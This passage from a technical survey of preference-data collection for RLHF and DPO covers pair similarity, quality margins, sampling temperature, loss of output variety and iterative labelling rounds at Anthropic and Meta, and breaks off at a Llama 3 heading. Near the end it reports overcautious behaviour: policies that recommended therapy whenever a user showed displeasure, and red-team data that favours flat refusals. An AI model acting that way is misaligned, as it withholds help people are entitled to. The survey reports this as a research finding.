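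The least similar pairs did only 3% to 4% better than random pairs on this measure, while the most similar pairs did 10% to 34% worse. The cluster-based pairs did best for all three models, which suggests that the most unusual answer isn't always informative. On this evidence, avoiding near-duplicates matters more than maximizing contrast.

A second test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has only one pair per prompt. The researchers trained on the less similar half of the pairs, the more similar half, or a random half. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with its starting point on 100 prompts. Training on the less similar half gave the highest win rate in all six combinations of model and dataset, 1 to 5 points above the random half. For the 7B model on helpfulness, the win rates were 80% with the less similar half, 76% with the random half and 78% with the more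 similar half.

Those differences are individually too small to be conclusive. The paper gives a 90% margin of error of 0.74 points, but its standard errors of 4.2 to 4.5 points imply a margin of about 7 points. The paper also claims that choosing dissimilar pairs saves 28% to 65% of the labelling work. That estimate comes from how quickly the gap in implicit scores grew, so it doesn't show that a team could reach the same response quality with that many fewer labels.

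GPT-4 relabelled 200 pairs from each group and agreed with the original labels more often when the responses were dissimilar, which likely explains the gains. Neither test sampled several responses from one model, so it is still unknown whether this rule beats random choice in that case.

### Scoring responses with two models

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, build a provisional scorer without training a reward model. They take a model that people like and a weaker one from the same family, and score a response by how much more probable the stronger model finds it:

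$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_S(y \mid x) - \log \pi_W(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_S$ is the stronger model and $\pi_W$ the weaker one. This has the same form as DPO's implicit score, with the stronger model as the tuned policy and the weaker one as the reference. Across 221 pairs of Llama and Mistral models, the score predicted human-verified preferences better when the two models were further apart in quality. When they were about equally good, it did little better than guessing.

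To build training data, Xu and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, marked the top-scoring one as preferred and picked the rejected one at random from the others, after filtering by length. They tuned the model with SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. In some versions they put instructions and examples for a domain, such as safety, before the prompt when computing the score. The adaptive version used instructions chosen to suit each prompt. The first column of the table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,850 human-checked comparisons, and the other columns describe the tuned model.

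| Scorer | RewardBench accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval, length-corrected (%) | ArenaHard (%) | Average AlpacaEval response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 22.9 | 22.3 | 1,899 |
| Weak gap between models, no instructions | 67.0 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 1,720 |
| Larger gap, no instructions | 77.2 | 39.9 | 34.6 | 2,008 |
| Larger gap, safety instructions throughout | 82.5 | 30.0 | 39.4 | 2,850 |
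| Larger gap, adaptive instructions | 82.6 | 40.7 | 37.4 | 2,229 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 90.4 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 1,651 |

The fourth and fifth rows show the problem of consistent bias. The two scorers were almost equally accurate on RewardBench, but the one with safety instructions made the tuned model's responses 50% longer, and the model's length-corrected win rate was 10.7 points lower. You can't tell from a scorer's overall accuracy which of its errors selection will amplify.

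Xu and colleagues claim that Dr. SoW's data gives better alignment than data from leading reward models. That holds on ArenaHard, which doesn't correct for length, but data from ArmoRM did much better on AlpacaEval. Dr. SoW also replaces the human label instead of choosing pairs for people to judge. A team could use its score to choose pairs and still have people label them, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

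### Why tuning reduces variety

Sampling settings that work for the starting model may fail after tuning. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two good responses, which score 1.1 and 1.0. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as likely to write the first response as the second. At $\beta = 1$ the split is 52 to 48, and at 0.1 it is 73 to 27. At 0.01 the first response is about 22,000 times as likely, so the policy almost never writes the second, even though it is nearly as good.

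*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to training for the highest average score, which concentrates probability on a few outcomes even when several are valid. Raising the temperature helps only a little. If tuning has made one word 22,000 times as likely as an alternative, the first is still 148 times as likely at a temperature of 2, and the higher temperature also makes unsuitable words more common elsewhere in the response.

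Bai and colleagues raised this concern about their own data collection in 2022. They noted that RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, and that this would make the comparisons they collected from it less diverse. Their KL penalty did little to preserve variety, because it was so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary.

To restore variety, Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers talk to several models at once. These included checkpoints from different points in RLHF training and different rounds of data collection, and models trained on different mixes of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Llama 2's use of different model variants serves a similar purpose. Bai and colleagues call this remedy partial and report no measurement of how much variety it restored. If one checkpoint nearly always wins, mixing models also brings back the risk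 that a policy learns to recognise which model wrote a response.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3 through each stage of tuning and evaluates 13 models on 15 tasks with four measures of diversity. The same tuning method led to different amounts of variety depending on the data used in earlier stages, so a team can't predict from the method alone how varied its next checkpoint's responses will be. The loss of variety came from the trained models themselves, not from writing out reasoning before an answer.

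Counting distinct candidates is one way to measure variety among samples. *Macro* (2026), which trains models to edit a text so that a classifier's prediction changes, drew ten candidates per input at a temperature of 1.1. For inputs where at least one edit succeeded, Gemma3-12B wrote 9.8 distinct candidates on average and Qwen3-4B wrote 8.1. Where none succeeded, Qwen3-4B averaged only 4.5, so more than half of its samples were repeats. Inputs with no successful edit produced no training pairs.

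### Direct tests of temperature

Few experiments vary the temperature and train on the resulting pairs. The clearest is in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), which tuned a 7B Mistral model on its own responses, labeled by a reward model. Lowering the temperature improved the tuned model's AlpacaEval results as long as the temperature stayed above 1. Much lower temperatures made the responses too similar, and the results got worse.

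The paper's explanation is that a lower temperature produces better rejected responses, which are harder to tell from the preferred ones and so teach the model more. A separate test on school mathematics supports this. The preferred response was always a correct solution, and rejecting wrong answers sampled at a moderate temperature trained a better model than rejecting wrong answers sampled at a high one. Both worked better than rejecting answers to other questions. But temperature changes the quality of both responses as well as their similarity, so the AlpacaEval experiment can't separate these effects.

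*Macro* also sampled at temperatures of 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5 with two models. The candidates became steadily more distinct, but the share that changed the classifier's prediction moved by only a few points and in no consistent direction. For that task, a higher temperature gave the selection step more to choose from with little downside. This may not hold for long chat answers, which can go wrong in many more ways.

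No published experiment appears to have varied the temperature while people labeled the pairs. The best temperature could well be different with human annotators, because they would disagree about nearly identical responses that a reward model can label consistently. It probably also changes during training, since a policy that has become more predictable needs a higher temperature to produce the same variety. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* therefore sets a separate temperature for each round.

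## Close calls and clear differences between the two responses

Labels are reliable when one response is much better than the other, and wasted when the two are nearly identical. But two equally good responses can have little in common, and a reward model can learn a lot from a label on such a pair. Experiments on which quality margins train the best model have given conflicting results, partly because researchers measured the margin in different ways.

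### Close in quality and alike in content

Two responses can be equally good but differ in content. For example, one response about autumn leaves might explain the breakdown of chlorophyll precisely but in dense technical language, while another is easy to follow but leaves out the red pigments. Two responses can also have nearly the same wording but differ in quality, as when one correctly says that chlorophyll breaks down and the other is identical except that it says chlorophyll builds up.

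A simple reward model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists properties of the response, such as accuracy and clarity, and $\theta$ lists the weight that annotators give to each. If $d$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first response a probability $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot d)$ of winning. The gradient of the label's log-probability is $(1-p)\,d$ if the first response wins and $-p\,d$ if it loses. The average outer product of this gradient with itself is

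$$I(d) = \big[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\big]\, d d^\top = p(1-p)\, d d^\top.$$

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. Summing it over the dataset and inverting the result approximates the remaining uncertainty in the estimated weights, so more information means a more precise reward model. The diagonal entries of the matrix sum to $p(1-p)\,\|d\|^2$, which measures the total information in one comparison. The table gives this total for three pairs when both true weights are 1.

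| Pair | Difference in accuracy and clarity | Score gap | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | $\lVert d\rVert^2$ | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copies | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Equally good but unlike | (2, −2) | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| One clearly better | (2, 1) | 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5 | 0.23 |

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the responses are equally good, and $\|d\|^2$ grows as their content diverges, so the best pair is close in quality but different in content. Near copies maximize the first factor but provide almost no information because $\|d\|^2$ is tiny. It would take 400 of them to match one comparison from the second row.

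The total doesn't show that each comparison is informative only about the direction in which its two responses differ. The second pair shows how annotators trade accuracy against clarity, but not how much they care about either. If the weights were 3 and 3 instead of 1 and 1, annotators would still split evenly. Comparisons like the one in the third row do help determine the overall scale of the weights, because the clearly better response would win 95% of the time with weights of 1 and 99.99% with weights of 3.

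If two responses differ in accuracy alone, the information is $p(1-p)d^2$, which peaks at a score gap of about 2.4, where annotators would choose the better response 92% of the time. So even under this theory, some pairs with fairly clear differences are worth comparing.

In a neural reward model, which has no fixed list of features, the gradient of the score with respect to the model's parameters plays the same role. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of preference training using outer products of differences between these gradients. The bound guarantees little about directions in which the responses in the dataset don't differ.

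### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires a value for $p$, but $p$ depends on the weights the team is trying to learn. In practice the team has to estimate $p$ with a partly trained model, so methods that choose pairs by expected information gain also have to estimate that model's uncertainty.

The formula also assumes that annotators judge only what they should. Suppose they unconsciously add half a point to the longer response. If the two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. If the longer one is 3 points worse, its chance of winning rises only from 5% to 8%. Length decides more of the labels on close pairs, so a reward model trained mainly on them learns more about the annotators' preference for length. The formula doesn't reveal this problem because it treats length like any other feature, and a pair equal in quality but different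 in length is highly informative about that feature's weight.

The reward model already accounts for some of the disagreement between annotators, since $p = 0.5$ means that labels split evenly. Random guessing doesn't by itself favour clear pairs. If annotators guess on a fifth of all comparisons, and the reward model allows for this, the information from a pair with no score gap falls by 36%, while the information from a pair with a gap of 3 falls by 76%. Clear pairs lose more because the size of their gap is estimated from the rare cases where annotators prefer the lower-scored response, and guessing produces the same labels. The result would be different if people guessed mostly on close pairs, which seems likely when both responses are long and look fine.

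Finally, the formula assumes there are many more comparisons than parameters. A model with billions of parameters can memorise the label on an evenly matched pair as if it were certain, even though another annotator might have chosen the other response.

### How Llama 2's reward models handled close pairs

For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta measured how reward models trained on human labels perform at different preference margins. Annotators chose the better response and marked how strongly they preferred it on a four-point scale. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, then measured how often each agreed with annotators on held-out comparisons of the same type.

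| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Safety reward model (%) | Helpfulness reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 80.7 |
| Better | 76.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| All comparisons | 64.5 | 63.2 |

The overall figures are near those for "slightly better", so close pairs must have made up much of the test data, and their share grew as Llama 2 improved. The reward model judged safety comparisons much more accurately when only the preferred response was safe. This was true of 18% of them, and the model picked the safe response about 94% of the time. Its accuracy was 57% when both responses were safe and 60% when both were unsafe.

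The low accuracy on the closest pairs may come from noisy labels rather than from the reward model. If the true score gap is 0.2, annotators choose the better response only 55% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match only 55% of their labels. Meta also found that annotators agreed with one another less when the responses were similar.

Meta used the strength ratings in training by adding a margin term to the reward model's loss:

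$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

Here $m$ is set by the annotator's rating and is different from the measured margin between the responses. In the stronger of two versions, it was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the closest pairs. Without $m$, if the model already scores the preferred response 3 points higher, the gradient pushing the scores apart is only 0.05. With $m = 3$ the gradient is 0.5, so training continues to widen the gap.

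The margin term had a small effect on the helpfulness reward model. Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, accuracy on the closest pairs fell from 54.5% to 54.3%, and overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%. A weaker version, with terms between 0 and 1, reached 63.0% overall. Meta considered accuracy on distinct responses the most important for improving the policy. The term also pushed scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the reward. With the term added, the Bradley–Terry formula no longer converts the scores into preference probabilities.

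The margin term gives clear pairs more influence, even though they provide less information under the information formula. These are compatible because the formula assumes a label that records only which response was preferred, while the margin term also uses the strength rating. The experiment compared different losses using all the comparisons, so it doesn't show how a reward model would perform if trained only on close pairs or only on clear ones.

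### Margins measured by a judge

He and colleagues tested how the score gap between the two responses affects training, using the same 8B policy, 70B judge and DPO set-up as in their comparison of response sources. The judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and they built datasets of equal size from pairs with a gap of 1, a gap of 2 or 3, or a gap of at least 4. Gaps of 2 or 3 gave the best average across benchmarks, 1.29 points above gaps of 1 and 5.42 points above gaps of at least 4.

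On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, small gaps trailed moderate ones by only 0.2 points, while large gaps trailed by 11.8. On AlpacaEval, small and large gaps trailed by 3.35 and 7.42 points, respectively. He and colleagues attribute the weakness of small gaps to noise and that of large gaps to overfitting. Their small-gap group excluded ties, which are the closest pairs.

He et al. also scored five responses to each prompt and compared training on prompts whose scores had low, middling or high variance. Prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less gave the best results, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 4.6 on ArenaHard. They attribute this to the value of fine distinctions. But five scores with a variance that low can't include two that differ by 4 or more, so the rule also removes every pair that their margin test found harmful. Both results may therefore reflect the same effect.

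Absolute quality mattered more than the gap between scores. With the distribution of gaps held constant, training on pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher on average, and 17.1 points higher on ArenaHard, than training on pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less. So a pair scored 9 and 7 is better for training than a pair scored 3 and 1. When the team added its rules one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs, the moderate-gap rule raised the average by 0.45 points and the high-score rule by another 1.36. This fits Pan and colleagues' earlier finding that DPO depends more on the preferred response than on the rejected one.

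Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reached a different conclusion about large gaps. They split UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the gap between their existing ratings, then trained an 8B Llama 3 model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates on AlpacaEval rose with the gap. Training on the close pairs was also slower and produced a smaller difference between the policy's implicit scores for the two responses.

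One suspected failure is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, so it can improve while both fall, as long as the rejected response falls further. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied probability of the correct label rises from 50% to 73%, although the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely than before.

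Pang and colleagues link displacement to nearly identical responses, but they selected pairs by how close the ratings were, which measures similarity in quality rather than wording. UltraFeedback takes its responses from different models, so two responses with similar ratings are unlikely to be near copies. A simpler explanation for the poor results is that a small rating gap is often just rating error.

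To fix this, they train in order from clear pairs to close ones, and switch from DPO to plain imitation of the preferred response for the closest 7,387 pairs, about a tenth of the data. Imitation can't displace the preferred response because it directly raises that response's probability. The table compares this method with ordinary DPO for the 8B Llama 3 model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-corrected (%) | AlpacaEval, uncorrected (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
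|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| DPO, then imitation on the closest tenth | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| DPO, then imitation on pairs with gaps below 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 | – |
| DPO, then imitation on pairs with gaps below 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | – |

Pang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but the score on ArenaHard fell by 3.8 points. The method also stopped working when a threshold of 1.5 sent more of the pairs, about half, to imitation. The length-corrected win rate then dropped to about its level before preference training. Either moderately close pairs are useful to DPO after all, or a long final phase of imitation undoes what the model learned from DPO.

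A separate test used DPO on the clearer pairs and varied the treatment of the closest tenth. Training the model to imitate the preferred responses in those close pairs gave a higher length-corrected win rate than discarding the pairs, so they still had some value. But imitating any good responses at the end of training might give the same gain, however much better they were than the rejected ones.

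In hard preference sampling, Zou and colleagues favour rejected responses that are nearly as good as the preferred one. They generated 100 additional responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and drew one rejected response $y$ for each training step with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is its score. They raised $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 during training, so early steps mostly used poor responses. By the end, a response scoring one point higher than another was about 150 times as likely to be drawn.

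On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with a 72B language model as the judge, their method won 58.7% of comparisons and lost 13.6% against DPO trained on the best and worst responses. On a second safety dataset, it won 56.1% and lost 11.2%. Twenty people rated responses to 30 prompts, giving the new method an average of 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82. The new method did not improve scores from an independent reward model, which were 0.430 against DPO's 0.431 on the first dataset and 0.407 against 0.417 on the second.

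Zou and colleagues emphasise another result, that the tuned policy's implicit scores separated preferred from rejected responses by 2.72 instead of 0.35. But the change of loss may account for some of this. With one sampled rejected response, their loss as written is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \log N\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of rejected candidates. This is Meta's margin term with $m = \log N$, or about 4.6 for 100 candidates, and it demands a wider gap whatever the rejected responses are. Because the method changed the loss, the order of training and the choice of rejected response together, the improvement can't be credited to close pairs alone.

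### Margins predicted by the policy

A judge's margin is available only after the judge has scored the responses. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used the policy's own implicit scores to choose pairs before labelling them. To make these scores nonzero, they first trained an 8B Llama 3 model with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The tuned policy then wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. For each prompt, they chose the pair with the smallest predicted gap, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses. PairRM, the small judge that Sun and colleagues also used, labelled the chosen pairs for another round of DPO.

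Training on the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps gave the best AlpacaEval results, followed by random pairs and then the pairs with the largest gaps. The order was the same whether PairRM or GPT-4 evaluated the final models. A second test took one random pair per prompt and selected prompts by the predicted gap. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps worked better than training on all 20,000, so the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps made the results worse. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest gaps to the 15,000 with the largest improved results markedly.

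The accuracy of the policy's predictions explains part of this. Its choice of the better response matched PairRM's label only about 55% of the time when it predicted a small gap, compared with 61% to 63% when it predicted a large one. Labels on the small-gap pairs therefore corrected more of its mistakes. Larger predicted gaps also tended to come with larger KL divergence from the reference model, which Yang and colleagues take as a rough sign of distribution shift.

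Selecting by small predicted gaps could also favour near copies, because similar text tends to get similar scores. This evidently did little harm with eight responses sampled at a temperature of 1, but it would probably do more with a policy whose responses vary less. Another limitation, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they treat every label as costing the same. Human annotators may need much longer on hard pairs, so a fair comparison would match labelling time as well as the number of labels.

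### Combining the two margins

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, argue that the two kinds of margin should be used together. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the gap between the policy's implicit scores equals the gap between the true rewards. The distance still to go on a pair is therefore roughly

$$M_{AP} = \big|r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big| - \big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|,$$

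where $r$ is a reward model's score and $\hat r_\theta$ is the policy's implicit score. The measure is high when the reward model sees a clear difference that the policy doesn't yet see. If both gaps are large, the policy has already learned the distinction, and if both are small there is little to learn.

The absolute values guard against wrong labels. In one example, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above a correct one, while the policy scored the correct answer 5.5 points higher. Without absolute values, the measure would be 11.7, almost seven times the dataset's average, and this mislabelled pair would be among the first selected. With them, the measure is 0.7 and the average is about 1.3. But selection then also misses pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong and the reward model is right.

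DPO's implicit scores are all zero before training, so Huang and colleagues used the score from SimPO, which is the average log-probability per token multiplied by $\beta$. They kept the 40% of pairs that ranked highest on each measure, about 24,000, and trained instruction-tuned models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, mainly with SimPO. Selecting by large reward-model gaps or by small policy gaps each beat a random 40%, and the combined measure did best. It beat random selection by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval for one model and 6.2 for the other, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on ArenaHard.

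The benefit of generating extra data from new prompts depended on the training method. The table shows the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of the 8B Llama 3 model after training on 10,000 initial pairs plus 10,000 additional ones.

| Additional 10,000 pairs | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, no selection | 42.7 | 35.8 |
| New prompts, largest reward-model gaps | 40.0 | 41.1 |
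| New prompts, highest combined measure | 42.8 | 43.8 |

With SimPO, choosing by the combined measure gained 8 points over unselected data, but with DPO the gain was 0.1, and choosing by the reward model's gap alone was worse than no selection. The prompts also differed between the second row and the last two, so the SimPO gain isn't due only to selection. The combined measure also requires tuning $\beta$, because the two gaps are on different scales. A very small $\beta$ makes the ranking depend only on the reward model's gap, and a very large one makes it depend only on the policy's.

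### How far the choice of measure explains the conflict

The table shows who measured the margin in each experiment and which pairs worked best. All five experiments trained policies directly, so the difference between reward models and DPO can't explain why their results differ.

| Study | Source of the margin | Model trained | Pairs that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 70B language model | 8B policy, DPO | Moderate gaps, both responses good |
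| Pang and colleagues | Ratings in UltraFeedback | 8B policy, DPO | Largest gaps |
| Zou and colleagues | Reward model | 8B policy, DPO and related losses | Large gaps first, then small ones |
| Yang and colleagues | The policy, before labelling | 8B policy, DPO | Smallest gaps |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward model and policy | 8B and 9B policies, SimPO and DPO | Large for the reward model, small for the policy |

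The source of the margin explains the sharpest contradiction, between Yang et al. and Pang et al. A judge's label is unreliable when its ratings of the two responses are close, because it barely distinguishes them. When the policy's implicit scores are close, the policy doesn't distinguish the responses, but the judge may still rate one clearly higher. Labels are most useful for pairs where the judge's ratings differ clearly and the policy's scores don't, and Huang et al.'s measure is designed to find these pairs.

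The source of the ratings doesn't explain why He and colleagues found large gaps harmful while Pang and colleagues found them best, since both used a language model's ratings. Their gap-size groups may overlap. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs differ by roughly a point or less, so Pang and colleagues' widest group probably contains many gaps that He and colleagues would call moderate. The groups may also differ in the quality of the preferred response. He and colleagues kept gaps similar when they tested quality, but neither paper reports keeping quality similar when testing gaps.

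The difference between reward models and policies matters when a team applies these results to RLHF. The information formula describes only how precisely a reward model learns its weights. DPO may do better with pairs in which both responses are good partly because it imitates a good answer, and a reward model gets no such benefit. A reward model might gain from these pairs for another reason, since Bai and colleagues suspected that theirs had seen too few good responses.

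In all five experiments, a model supplied the labels. Models label close pairs more consistently than people do, so the experiments may make these pairs look more useful than they would be with human annotators.

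## Collecting comparisons in rounds with an updated model

A pair of responses that teaches the policy a lot when tuning begins may teach it little a few weeks later, because the policy no longer writes anything like either of them. Developers therefore often collect comparisons in rounds, with a newer version of the policy writing the responses each time. Round $k$ has six steps:

1. The latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$, writes two or more responses to each prompt. In the first round, this is the model before preference tuning.
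2. Annotators label a pair for each prompt, which gives a new batch of comparisons.
3. The team builds a training set from the new batch, either alone or with some or all of the older batches.
4. It trains a reward model $R_k$ on this set.
5. It tunes a policy against $R_k$ to get $\pi_k$, starting from the original model or from $\pi_{k-1}$.
6. It compares $\pi_k$ with $\pi_{k-1}$ and, if the new policy is better, returns to step 1.

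A team that uses DPO skips step 4 and tunes the policy directly on the training set. In both cases, the data are one round behind the policy. $R_k$ is trained on responses that $\pi_{k-1}$ generated, but in step 5 it scores responses from a policy that is still changing. Collecting comparisons in rounds reduces distribution shift but does not remove it.

### Whether the loop settles

Each reward model shapes what the next policy writes, and those responses shape the next reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, relate this to performative prediction, a theory of predictions that change the thing they predict. Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the policy that results from tuning against a reward model with parameters $\theta$. A reward model with parameters $\hat\theta$ is stable if

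$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\pi(\hat\theta)}(\theta),$$

which means that retraining it on the responses it led to would leave it unchanged. The theory guarantees that repeated retraining reaches such a point if the loss is well behaved and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. Reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition, because a slight change in scores can move the policy a long way.

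The length example shows both outcomes. Suppose the reward model is again linear in length, the team trains only on the newest batch, and each round restarts from the original policy. With $\beta = 1$, the first round gives a slope of 3 and a policy that mostly writes length 4. Comparisons from that policy give a slope of about $-1.1$, and the next policy writes a single line 75% of the time. Nearly all its responses have length 0 or 1, so the slope returns to 3 and the cycle repeats. Average true quality is about 0.75 in every round, half its value before tuning.

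With $\beta = 3$ the policy moves less in each round and the swings shrink. The slope goes from 3 to 1.0, then 2.5, then 1.5, and settles near 1.9. Average quality ends at about 2.0, above the original 1.5 but slightly below the first round's 2.2, because a straight line still can't fit the curve.

The more flexible reward model, $aL + bL^2$, settles even with $\beta = 1$. If the first round happens to produce the straight line, the second batch contains enough pairs of different lengths to identify the true curve. The next policy writes responses of length 1 in 91% of cases, average quality rises to 2.9, and later batches give the same curve.

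That policy writes a response of length 4 only once in about 22,000 responses, so later batches contain almost no evidence that very long responses are bad. The flexible model can still infer that they are bad from the shape of the curve. A reward model that learned a separate score for each length would have to keep the second batch in its training data, or it could repeat the mistake that the second round corrected.

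### OpenAI's early work and Anthropic's weekly updates

OpenAI used versions of this loop from the start of its work on RLHF. In 2019 its researchers collected labels while the policy was training, which helped with summarisation but made little difference on simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a positive tone. Labelling and training at the same time was difficult, so for a summarisation project in 2020 OpenAI alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining on all the labels collected so far. For InstructGPT in 2022, most comparisons came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and some came from policies trained with RLHF.

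Anthropic's 2022 project updated its models about once a week for roughly five weeks. Bai and colleagues had found that reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of very good responses in the data. A policy trained to score well should write responses in that range, so they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current policies. Each round, they added the labels to the existing data and trained new reward models and policies. They called this "online" training, although they trained a fresh policy each time instead of continuing with the previous one.

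The table shows how many comparisons came from each source and how often the final reward model agreed with annotators on held-out comparisons from that source. In red-teaming conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses.

| Model that wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
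| Starting model, usually best of 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF models, updated weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The final reward model gave the weekly models' responses the highest scores, so the loop supplied more good responses. The falling accuracy may only reflect narrower score gaps, as with high-scoring pairs in general. A perfect reward model would match 74% of the labels if every pair had a score gap of 1.05, and 67% if every pair had a gap of 0.71.

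Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online policy to one trained only on the older data. But the online policy had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues also compared two 52B policies trained with identical settings. One used 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

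The gain in this test therefore came from the data's content, not its size. It can't be credited to fresh responses alone, because a third of the mixture was best-of-16 responses from the starting model. Those might have produced much of the gain, and no run tested them separately. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would favour the later labels.

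Bai and colleagues updated their reward model weekly, but it still overrated the policy trained on it. They had crowdworkers compare checkpoints of the final policy, then converted both the workers' choices and the reward model's scores to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The ratings based on the reward model's scores were much higher than those based on the workers' choices.

Much of the difference came from the conversations the policy was responding to. During tuning, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' tests, the models being compared had written every earlier reply too. When the reward model scored these conversations, its predictions moved closer to the crowdworkers' choices. A new batch for a chat model should therefore contain new conversations as well as new final replies.

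More rounds of red-teaming data might not have helped either, because of how Anthropic collected it. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at each turn, so conversations grew more harmful and the data rarely showed how to handle a harmful request well. If a flat refusal is the least harmful response available, more comparisons of this kind would mostly confirm that refusing is safe. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues attribute to tuning too hard for harmlessness. They planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead of the more harmful one.

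### Llama 2's weekly batches

Touvron and colleagues collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. They gathered new comparisons before each tuning round because they believed a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it is never trained on the latest policy's responses. The table shows how the batches grew.

| Batch | Comparisons in the batch | Total so far | Newest batch's share of the total | Average response length (tokens) |
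|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 100% | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 41% | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 30% | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 21% | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 18% | 259 |

The batches grew because Meta added annotators and the annotators became faster. As a result, the data stayed recent without Meta having to discard old comparisons. The last four batches contain 55% of the comparisons, while the first seven contain only 20%.

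Meta trained five RLHF versions, V1 to V5, from these batches, roughly one for every three batches. In the batch after each new version, it sampled from both that version and the previous one to check for regressions on new prompts without extra labelling.

Labels became less informative as the policy improved. The share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 weeks, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to annotators having to choose between two equally good responses. Meta also asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, so the prompts may explain part of the change.

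Meta's reward models became more accurate with more data, and accuracy was still rising with the last batches. But the Llama 2 results don't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because each week also increased the total amount of data, the annotators gained experience, and the prompts changed. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch and could have used them to separate some of these effects, but it reported accuracy on all the held-out comparisons combined.

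Meta found one drawback to relying on recent data. Through V4, it tuned the policy by sampling several responses to each prompt, keeping the one that the reward model scored highest and training the policy to imitate it. For V3, it used only samples from V2. V3 was better overall but worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all earlier ones. It says this solved the problem but gives no figures. The forgetting came from the responses that the policy imitated, so it doesn't show that a reward model would forget in the same way.

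The best sampling temperature also changed with tuning. When Meta drew 10 to 100 samples from an RLHF version and kept the best, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest scores.

### Llama 3's six rounds

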